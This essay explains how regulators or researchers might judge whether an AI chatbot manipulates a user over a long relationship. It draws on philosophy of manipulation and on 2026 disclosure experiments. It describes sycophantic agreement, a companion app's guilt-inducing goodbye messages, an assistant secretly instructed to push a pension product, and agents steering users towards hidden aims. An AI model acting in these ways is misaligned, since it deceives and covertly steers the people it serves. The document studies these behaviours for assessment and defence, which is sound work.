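# How to judge whether an AI system is manipulating a user over a long relationship

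## What has to be judged when an AI system influences someone for months

AI manipulation is when an AI system, usually a chatbot, changes what people believe or do by means other than honest argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using OpenAI's ChatGPT at 700 million a week, and the number using companion apps, chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant, in the tens of millions. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on manipulation has mostly looked at single sessions. Someone who talks with the same system for half a year is in a different position, and a regulator, court or researcher who wants to assess what the system has done to that person first needs some vocabulary.

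### The terms

Influence is the broadest term and a neutral one. It covers any effect one party has on what another believes, wants or does. Rational persuasion is influence through honest reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject. Being able to weigh the reasons matters as much as their honesty. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count arguments as manipulation in disguise, rather than rational persuasion, if they use a language or technical vocabulary that the listener cannot follow.

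Coercion is influence by force or by threats that remove acceptable alternatives. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually consider wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgement as everyday examples. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, particularly whether concealment, faulty reasoning or pressure makes influence manipulative.

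Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that coercion changes a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options as they were and corrupts how the person chooses among them. The absence of a threat is therefore weak evidence that no manipulation took place. An assessor can look for a threat when checking for coercion, but checking for manipulation requires reconstructing how the person made up their mind.

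A commitment is something a person binds themselves to, such as a cause, a relationship, a plan or a recurring payment. Commitments deserve separate attention because they are harder to undo than opinions. They also tend to leave dated documents, which help an assessor.

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, while other authors reserve it for the rational kind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defends the broad use, arguing that people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix the two. A fitness coach who cites health research and also shames the client's body, an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, does both. An experiment that finds an AI system persuasive therefore doesn't show that it is manipulative. A verdict on a long relationship may also apply to only some parts of it.

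### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

The accusation "the app manipulated her" combines two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates: which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question).

A broad definition of manipulation can show an assessor what to examine, but it can't establish that the influence is wrong. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and adds that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. Then it would be wrong to dress well for a job interview, because a good suit influences the interviewer without giving much reason to hire the person wearing it.

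Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The encyclopedia's test case is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations, here the lives saved, can outweigh it. Another view is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that some settings, such as a game that involves misdirection, cancel the presumption entirely. Marcia Baron combines the two views. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, but he also counts much of the tact that gets people through awkward conversations as manipulation.

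It makes sense for an assessor to establish how the system influenced the user, without using words that imply a verdict, before asking whether anything justifies that influence. A good result is relevant to the justification, but it does not show that no manipulation took place. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a woman into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. It is plausible both that he did nothing wrong on balance and that an honest way of helping her would have been better.

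### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Process harm is the wrong in how someone influences a person, whatever the result. Outcome harm is damage that results from the changed belief or action. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes the same distinction.

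The two kinds of harm require different evidence. To find process harm, an assessor needs the messages, any instructions behind them, and some idea of how the user took them. Finding outcome harm requires a baseline, meaning what the user would have believed or done without the influence under assessment. The assessor has to estimate this baseline because nobody can observe it directly for a single person.

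El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on process, partly because outcomes have many other causes and depend heavily on the individual. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. This is a good reason for developers to focus on process when they want to prevent harm. That focus is less helpful for judging a single relationship afterwards, because the assessor usually starts from an outcome, such as a resignation, and works backwards. The assessor's task would be easier if manipulative tactics reliably predicted bad outcomes, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* raises this only as a possibility to test.

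### Why assistants tend to please

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a model on enormous quantities of text until it can continue a text plausibly. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. In a common version, people compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly.

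This procedure rewards approval at the moment of rating. Approval and accuracy often go together, but a rater may well like a warm, confident answer that is wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that the method may reward models for manipulating users, even if no developer intends it. Mitchell and colleagues add that current techniques respond to people's immediate preferences and do not penalise a decline in those preferences over a long period.

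The best-known by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which larger models agreed more readily with users who gave wrong answers, in arithmetic as well as politics. Those models are long out of date, but Bengio and colleagues still described sycophantic behaviour as frequent in February 2026. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) distinguish sycophancy, which they treat as undue agreement, from manipulation, which they treat as covert or exploitative influence. They suggest the two may be linked, because agreeable replies may bring a user back and encourage further disclosures that a system could later exploit, but they present this as a mechanism to test.

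Memory and personalisation matter because they can carry such disclosures from one session to another. This requires only stored notes, without retraining the model. Because people use one assistant for work, shopping and family quarrels, a fact from one area of life can shape advice in another.

Personalisation means that the system fits its replies to what it has inferred about the user. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots, contrasts it with customisation, in which users choose the settings themselves and so are more likely to know what has changed. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation as such. It helps someone with a history of burnout to hear reasons for taking a break that fit that history. But knowing that a person is anxious also makes fearmongering more effective. The evidence on how much personalisation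 adds to persuasion is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report gains of around 3 percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

### What duration adds

An assessor needs the order and dates of messages as well as their words, because a series of individually harmless messages may still do harm. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who sampled single replies could pass every one. Across sessions, however, the assistant may keep confirming the same account, in terms it has learned the user accepts, until alternatives become harder to consider. Mitchell and colleagues compare ten signs of mental distress within one conversation, which may be mere curiosity, with ten spread over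 ten weekly sessions, which may indicate a more serious pattern.

Both papers rely on illustrations, so they don't establish how often this happens. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) offers experimental evidence that short chats can shift moral judgements, but its suggestion that subtle effects grow large over time is an extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows users over long periods.

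Trust can also grow, as in one longer-term study that Andriella and colleagues describe, where participants tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. Growing trust alone doesn't count against a system, because people are more receptive to good arguments from a source they trust, but the same receptiveness leaves them open to manipulation. An assessor would want to know whether the user still checked the system's claims in the fifth month, and whether the system had earned the trust by being right.

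A user's standards may change along with their beliefs. If months of conversation have changed what someone regards as a good reason, or as good company, their satisfaction at the end reflects the changed standard. Li and colleagues draw on research into media use, which describes a loop in which people choose content that fits their views, and the content then shapes the views that guide their next choice. The assistant's earlier replies may likewise influence what a user asks for next. The user's requests and satisfaction are therefore relevant evidence, but weaker after six months than at the start.

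People also change for reasons unrelated to an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues mention ageing, shifts in personality and new circumstances, any of which can alter a person's goals over months. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the isolation may have led to the use, or both. Often the user wanted the change, such as more confidence or less loneliness. Li and colleagues therefore require an assessor to specify an adverse outcome and examine its relationship to the AI use before calling a change harmful.

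### Four cases

Four invented cases let us try different criteria on the same facts. In each, the relationship lasts for months without threats, and the user reports being satisfied. A judgment of manipulation therefore can't rest on coercion or on a complaint from the user.

A user asks an assistant to argue for giving to charity. The assistant does so openly, and after four months the user pledges 10% of their income. Since the user invited the influence and knew its direction, this looks like rational persuasion, and a criterion under which it counts as manipulation is probably too broad. An assessor would still have to read the arguments, because an assistant can be open about its aim and still cite inaccurate evidence or leave the user no room to reject it.

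An inventor tells an assistant that his colleagues are suppressing his discovery. The assistant agrees with him in 300 conversations, and he resigns. The assistant did not plant the idea, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted him to leave his job. His theory may be true, so an assessor would need to check it, ideally with someone other than the inventor. The judgement depends mostly on what he would have done otherwise. He might have resigned just as soon without an assistant, or he might have dropped the theory after one sceptical reply.

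The companion user's app tells her it is sad whenever she leaves. She gives up a weekly evening with friends and renews her subscription for a year. She can see that the message appeals to her feelings, but she may not know why the app produces it. El-Sayed and colleagues list expressions of emotional dependence on the user among the features that build rapport. They also hold that such displays always carry a risk of deception, because they think AI systems have no emotions. An assessor would want to know whether she believes the app is really sad, who designed the message and for what purpose, and whether she was already losing interest in the evenings with her friends.

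Suppose an investor buys a pension product after talking to an assistant that has a secret instruction to favour it, and everything the assistant says is true. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats or to deploy AI sales agents, so commercial pressure of this general kind is plausible. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which closely fits this case. It also cites an experiment in which agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term shifts in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. An assessor could not find the problem by reading the transcript alone, because every sentence in it is accurate. They would also need the instruction and a list of what the assistant left out. The product may still suit the investor,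 which would make this a case of process harm without outcome harm.

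## Is manipulation hidden influence?

The pension sale seems wrong because the investor did not know about the instruction to favour the product. The investor heard nothing false and faced no threat. On one influential account, which generalises from cases like this, to manipulate people is to influence them in a way they cannot see.

### The covert influence view

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe manipulation as "hidden influence". More fully, they define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

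The definition requires intention, so an assistant that lists options alphabetically, and so happens to favour whichever comes first, is not manipulating anyone. It also requires covertness, which excludes rational persuasion and coercion, because an argument or a threat normally works only if the person notices it. Vulnerabilities include both biases that most people share, such as judging a price by the first figure they saw, and one individual's fears or hopes. Deception is a special case of manipulation on this view, because a manipulator can covertly influence someone by planting a false belief, but can also influence their desires and emotions without saying anything untrue.

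Whether an advert is manipulative can depend on things its target does not see. In an example from Susser and colleagues, a doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to influence visitors covertly. But if the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advert appears only to people whom the advertiser suspects of being depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulative. The wording could be the same in both cases, so an assessor who read only the advert would miss the difference.

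The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the political theorist Alan Ware, who in 1981 described manipulation as influence that the target does not know about or does not understand. In 2005, Alan Strudler made the more cautious claim that changing a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" is sufficient for manipulation, though he did not think this was a complete account of it. His claim leaves room for open manipulation, which Susser and colleagues rule out. "Only because" also means that the person's ignorance has to make a difference. If the investor would have bought the same product after reading the secret instruction, the case does not meet Strudler's condition, even though the influence was hidden.

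The main argument for the covert influence view is that people can neither resist nor consent to an influence they cannot see. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to talk them into a job can ask questions, allow for the friend's enthusiasm, or happily go along with it. Susser and colleagues add that people who later discover a hidden influence feel "played", because they realise that they misunderstood their own motives. They conclude that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy, even when its benefits justify it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous. If so, an assessor would have to test for a loss of autonomy rather than assume it.

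This is a good argument for taking concealment seriously. Whether all manipulation involves concealment is another matter.

### Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure

Many tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative are obvious. The encyclopedia mentions a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Neither the pressure nor its purpose is secret. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses an example from Anne Barnhill, who holds that someone can be fully aware of a guilt trip, still feel guilty and act on that guilt. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that people complain about obviously manipulative advertising. If manipulation were hidden by definition, this complaint would make no sense, because noticing an advert's manipulation would prove that it was not manipulation.

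The companion app's user is in a similar position. When the app tells her it feels sad that she is leaving, she sees the message, feels its effect on her and could probably say what it is meant to make her do.

The encyclopedia discusses a revision proposed by Radim Belohrad, in which only the intention has to be hidden. In his view, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This accounts for many cases in which the influence itself is open. For example, you may know that a colleague is urging you to take a job elsewhere but not that the colleague wants your office. But it does not account for the teenager, whose intention is as obvious as the nagging. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators can plausibly deny their aims. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this solves the problem, since nagging and peer pressure do not seem to depend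 on deniability.

Susser and colleagues instead suspect that people who openly use guilt have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. On their account, this is attempted manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only while the target is unaware of it. That is plausible for someone who sulks and insists that nothing is wrong, but much less so for the teenager, who has not tried to hide anything.

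Jongepier and Klenk describe two more ways to defend the view. A defender could classify open guilt trips and pressure as coercion. But coercion removes acceptable alternatives, and a parent who refuses to buy the phone faces nothing worse than more nagging. A defender could instead distinguish two senses of knowing, so that a person can know as a matter of fact that an app is influencing them but lose awareness of this while absorbed in it. This may describe the companion user well. She might explain the app's design to a friend during the day and still feel at night that she is abandoning someone. But "hidden" would then cover influences a person can describe accurately, and an assessor could hardly ever establish that an influence was open.

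None of these repairs deals convincingly with plain nagging, so it seems better to treat concealment as a common mark of manipulation than as its definition. Concealing something important counts towards a verdict of manipulation, but a system may still have manipulated the user by pressure even if the assessor finds nothing concealed.

### Four things a user may not know

An assessor also has to say what was hidden. Jongepier and Klenk mention the manipulator's intentions, the process of influence and its intended outcome. For chat assistants, it is useful to separate four facts, because a user can know some and not others: that the user is talking to an AI, that the AI is trying to change the user's mind, whose goal this serves, and how the influence works.

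The donor had asked an AI to argue for giving to charity, so they knew what it was, what it was trying to do and who had requested it. They may not have known how the arguments worked. Perhaps the assistant began each session with a story about one child because such stories had moved the donor before. If not knowing this were enough for manipulation, hardly any persuasion would be free of it, since few people can say why one true example moved them and another didn't. The second half of Susser and colleagues' condition helps here, because it concerns whether the person could easily have found out. The donor could have asked why the assistant kept telling these stories, or asked for the best case against giving. An assessor would look for such questions in the record and check whether the answers were honest.

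The investor knew that the adviser was an AI and may have realised that it was recommending one product quite firmly, but did not know whose goal the recommendation served. Nothing in the conversation was false or odd enough to reveal this, so the investor could not easily have found out. If the investor had asked whether the adviser favoured any provider and it had denied this, the case would be simpler, because the assessor could point to a lie.

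The investor's case clearly fits the short definition, hidden influence. The full definition also requires the assessor to name the vulnerability that the assistant exploited, and the best candidate is the investor's assumption that the advice was impartial. There is a reason to read "vulnerability" broadly enough to include this assumption, even though trusting an adviser is arguably sensible rather than a weakness. A narrower reading would exclude a case that looks like manipulation to most people.

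This view helps least with the inventor's case. He may not have known that assistants tend to agree with their users, so part of how the influence worked may have been hidden from him. But as far as the case shows, nobody intended to influence him, and Susser and colleagues would not call unintended influence manipulation.

### Would the influence survive disclosure?

Strudler's "only because" suggests a practical test. The assessor picks a fact that the user did not know and asks whether the influence would still have worked if the user had known it at the time. If the investor would have compared other pensions after learning of the instruction, the purchase depended on concealment. The donor's pledge did not depend on concealment if the donor would have made the same pledge after reading a full account of the assistant's methods.

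The result depends on revealing the right fact at the right time. Telling the investor "this is an AI" would change nothing. The test concerns what the investor would have done if told about the instruction before signing the contract. Revealing it today and asking whether the investor still likes the product is a different test, because the investor has now signed and perhaps defended the decision to a spouse.

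An assessor can only estimate this, as with any baseline. But researchers can randomly assign people to see a disclosure or not and then compare the group averages, as several teams did with chatbots in studies published in 2026.

### What the disclosure experiments found

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure. They had 1,500 UK adults chat for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues, chosen because an earlier study had found fairly strong persuasion on them. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal this goal. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the information on the survey page differed. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and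 the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label. Among people who saw the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% said so afterwards.

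The instructions also changed how people judged the conversation. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, but people who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label. Whether users feel manipulated therefore depends partly on what they have been told about the system.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so they cannot tell which of these mattered. They also presented the chat to all participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so everyone had some idea whose goal it served. Their result is therefore strong evidence about hiding an attempt to persuade, but weaker evidence about hiding a sponsor, which is the problem in the investor's case.

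A much vaguer warning had an effect of similar size in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, not yet peer-reviewed). Some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8–59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could tell from the conversation anyway.

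DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned people about political bias instead. Their 2,144 US respondents each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. They each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the conversation, some respondents read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. It cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16–40%).

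The largest reduction came from an interface that exposed tactics during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the agent's third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic, and they could click to see the tactic and the aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

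The researchers could produce accurate tags because they had made the agent plan its tactic before each reply and could read the plan. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Users of a commercial product could not count on similar protection, because they normally can't see the operator's instructions or the model's plans.

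### Why a drop in persuasion does not prove manipulation

These percentages, including 28% for a truthful chatbot and 78% for a harmful one, don't form a scale because the experiments used different models, topics and outcome measures and disclosed very different amounts of information.

The study by DiGiuseppe and Robison is the best evidence against treating a drop in persuasion as proof of manipulation. Their warning made the source look hostile without revealing any trick in the chatbot's arguments, yet persuasion fell by more than a quarter. Warned respondents wrote more and argued back more, which the researchers interpret as defending a partisan position. Their trust in AI chatbots in general also fell slightly. If someone told the donor that the assistant favoured a party the donor dislikes, the donor might well cancel the pledge, but an assessor would learn nothing from this about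 the quality of the arguments.

Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, which suggests that their warning did more than spread general suspicion. But people may have distrusted this particular chatbot without changing their opinion of AI in general. In the housing experiment, Orchinik and Rand also randomly varied whether the chatbot used facts or emotional appeals. If warnings worked mainly by exposing manipulation, one might expect them to weaken emotional appeals more than facts. Yet the effect of the warnings did not vary significantly across all the pooled estimates, including those for both strategies. This is only a rough check, because emotional appeals can be fair and a selection of facts can be misleading.

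Sometimes distrust is the correct response. An investor who learns about the secret instruction has good reason to give the recommendation less weight, even if every statement in it is true, because the investor can't know what the assistant left out. A change of mind would then show that the investor had wrongly assumed the assistant was impartial, which supports a charge of concealment.

An assessor could also test the arguments separately from their source by showing comparable investors the same statements from an adviser they have no reason to distrust. Only some of the investors would see the omitted information. If that information changes their choice, the assistant's selection of facts contributed to its influence. If it doesn't, distrust is the more likely explanation for a drop after disclosure. None of the four studies made this comparison.

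Influence that persists after disclosure can also be manipulative. The 6.3-point effect that remained after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the instructions may reflect good evidence, but pressure can also work when people can see it, as with guilt trips. In the DISARM experiment, the disclosures lowered people's opinion of the agent's ethics more than their intention to act on its advice.

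Averages also can't show how a warning would affect a particular person. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, 34.4% of respondents completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. If the warning only prevented reversals and never caused any, about two thirds of the people who changed their minds would have done so despite it, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. To judge whether a warning would have changed the investor's decision, an assessor would need evidence about that investor, such as earlier questions about commissions or a history of refusing sponsored products.

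### One notice and months of use

All four studies tested disclosure within a single conversation, at most minutes after the user saw the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as users get used to the notice. Showing it more often may not solve this. The 12 people interviewed for DISARM after trying a prototype rarely used a panel of warnings that stayed open beside the chat, and some considered repeated warnings a potential burden. The final interface interrupts the user once and leaves most of the detail optional.

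Susser and colleagues describe a related process in which people who are used to a technology, such as a device or an app, attend to what it gives them and stop noticing the technology itself. After five months, the companion user probably pays little attention to a line at the top of the screen saying that her companion is an AI.

A notice may also be out of date or too general. The operator of the investor's assistant might add the secret instruction in the fourth month, after the investor has accepted the terms of service. Susser and colleagues argue that knowing you are a target is not enough to neutralise manipulation, because you must also understand who is behind it, what strategies they use and why. A line in the terms about possible sponsored content gives the investor very little of this understanding when the assistant discusses pensions.

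Telling users about an AI's hidden aim afterwards does not fully make up for the delay. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told everyone what the agent's hidden aim had been. People who had seen the disclosures during the chat still rated the agent's advice lower than people who had only just found out. This difference appeared after one short conversation, and how large it would be after half a year of daily advice is unknown.

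The assessor should also be cautious about relying on a user's memory of what they were told. In the UK experiment, 29.5% of the participants who had seen no label recalled one when asked in the same survey. Dated copies of the screens and terms the investor saw would be much better evidence of what the investor knew in the fifth month than the investor's memory would.

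## Faulty reasoning and pressure as marks of manipulation

If open nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, it must be for some reason other than concealment. Philosophers have suggested that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, that it tricks them into a faulty mental state, or that it puts them under pressure short of coercion. A faulty mental state is a belief, desire or emotion that fails to meet the standards that apply to it, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt. The companion user's case is a useful test of these ideas because the app's message isn't hidden from her and researchers have studied how real companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

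### Bypassing reason

Rational persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, so manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses this weighing. The best argument for this definition is that it handles extreme cases well. If a subliminal advert could make you buy a drink without any thought, almost everyone would call it manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such adverts almost certainly don't work as people imagine, and that a definition built on them sets a very high bar for what counts as manipulation. It would exclude many guilt trips, because someone who gives in to one has usually thought about it first.

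The view that manipulation bypasses reason becomes too broad if every non-rational influence counts as bypassing it. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, yet they aren't obviously manipulative. Neither is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. A defender of the view could allow that some appeals to emotion are rational, but would then have to say which ones, and that is more or less the original question.

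The best-known counterexample comes from Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). Jones, a fictional candidate for US president, doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies because he needs the votes of religious conservatives. If the quotations win him those votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters. Yet his plan depends on their reasoning, since they have to notice the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat this as a reason to support him.

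Perhaps Jones subverts the voters' reason without bypassing it, since better-informed voters would probably choose differently. Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert". One is producing a state of mind in which people can't think properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a doctor can put a patient off a treatment just by using a bias the patient already has. If the doctor truthfully says that 10% of patients die, the patient may refuse a treatment she would have accepted if told that 90% survive.

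"Subvert" could instead mean stopping people's reasoning from serving their own ends. That definition covers the doctor, but not James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James gives him the best available arguments against God's existence, and Jacques, after careful reflection, accepts them and kills himself. Given his other beliefs, his reasoning worked as it should. One could reply that good reasoning must also respond to the reasons a person actually has, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. Gorin nevertheless concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons and sound arguments.

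An assessor should therefore be careful with evidence that the user thought things through. The investor may have compared fees, asked sensible questions and drawn the right conclusion from what the assistant said. That would show that the investor reasoned well, but the assistant could still have relied on that reasoning to sell the product.

### Trickery and faulty mental states

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person believes they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters in the situation. On this view, describing a famine vividly so that a listener gives it proper weight is not manipulative, even though it works through emotion.

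The account can therefore distinguish between emotional appeals, which the bypassing definition struggled to do. Barnhill gives two examples in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. In one, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty and cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong, until she feels guilty and returns it. He uses guilt both times, but only the guilt about the holiday is unwarranted.

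Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but revises it. She counts influence as manipulation only if it succeeds. The influence must also act on the mind fairly directly, so secretly drugging someone until they agree would not qualify. She also excludes lying and simple intimidation, though she admits that these exclusions look ad hoc.

Her last change concerns self-interest. If an adviser persuades a president to invade a country by telling him it will get him re-elected, the president is more selfish than he should be, but Barnhill doesn't think he has been manipulated. She therefore counts influence as manipulation only if the person falls short of the ideals in a way that typically goes against their interests, or probably does so in the present case. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes the heart medicine he needs still manipulates him, because giving in to that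 sort of influence typically doesn't serve a person's interests. Likewise, the donor's pledge may do a great deal of good, but the assessor would still have to ask whether the assistant used exaggerated guilt to get it.

Calling a belief or emotion faulty also requires a standard. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) sets out three options: an objective standard, the target's or the influencer's. Noggle chose the influencer's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for how much anger or shame a situation deserves, and he thought that under the target's standards, people could never know whether they were manipulating someone. His choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, since liars say what they believe to be false.

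A drawback of this view is that it doesn't count sincere but self-serving people as manipulative. According to Werner, Noggle accepted that someone who sulks for attention does not act manipulatively if they really believe they are entitled to it. Werner invents a man called Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon. When he plays on their feelings to serve himself, he isn't leading them away from what he considers ideal for them, so he isn't manipulating them. Worse, when Egon weakens and treats someone kindly, he does lead them away from that ideal, so his kindness counts as manipulation.

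Werner isn't satisfied with the alternatives either. If we used the target's own standards, we would miss cases where someone exploits a person already prone to irrational guilt. Purely objective standards imply that an influencer could manipulate someone towards a view that both of them sincerely hold after reflection. Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standards for blaming individuals and objective ones for public policy, but Werner fears this would split manipulation into two concepts.

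Objective standards seem the most workable for judging an AI system, because it is unclear whether a system has standards or intentions of its own. Barnhill's published definition of 2014, as the encyclopedia quotes it, also drops her draft's reference to the manipulator's ideals. An assessor could reduce the effect of disagreements by relying on clear faults, such as an investor's false belief that a pension's fees are as low as the assistant said. Reasonable assessors will differ on whether a donor feels too much sympathy for distant strangers, so that judgment should carry little weight.

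The counterexamples from the discussion of hidden influence also apply to the trickery account. A parent who buys a phone to end weeks of nagging may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings, and correctly believes that the nagging will stop.

### Pressure short of coercion

If manipulation is a form of pressure, nagging is easy to classify as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whom the encyclopedia quotes, described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best but agrees for the sake of the relationship. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. This account is attractive because it places manipulation between an argument and a threat, where many people would expect it. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver drew the upper boundary of manipulation at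 incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

Defining all manipulation as pressure fails on cases of pure trickery. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by feeding his suspicions and never makes a demand for him to resist. Most philosophers who write about pressure avoid this problem by claiming only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

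Even that more modest claim has a possible counterexample. In Barnhill's case, you and a stranger grab the same coat at a sale. The stranger glares and says you'll be sorry if you don't let go. You don't believe he will hurt you, but you let go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation, because the stranger overpowers your will without changing it. Joel Rudinow had already argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness. In his example, which Barnhill retells, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife seduces him to keep him at home. She readily admits her aim, and he could still go, but she appeals to a desire that he would rather not act on just then.

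### Whether one definition is possible

The simplest answer is that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers the clear cases but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. In 2020 Noggle proposed that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. In his 2025 version, trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. The claim about pressure is open to doubt, because a parent pestered into buying a child a phone may have judged that a quiet house was worth it.

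Others have given up on a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that deceptiveness, pressure, ulterior motives and similar features are all related to manipulation, but that none is necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen wrote in 2025 that influences resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees. Relevant features include exploiting someone's vulnerabilities, having effects that person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Barnhill found Ackerman's view tempting and joked that she would fall back on it when her readers produced their "seventeen counter-examples" to her own.

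An assessor can judge a case before this dispute is settled. Barnhill has since suggested, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that agreeing on a definition often matters less than isolating the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. For example, an assessor can check the claim that an app made a user feel guilty about things that gave her no reason for guilt. The developer can also work out what to change from that claim, but not from the bare claim that the app manipulated her.

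### From definitions to mechanisms

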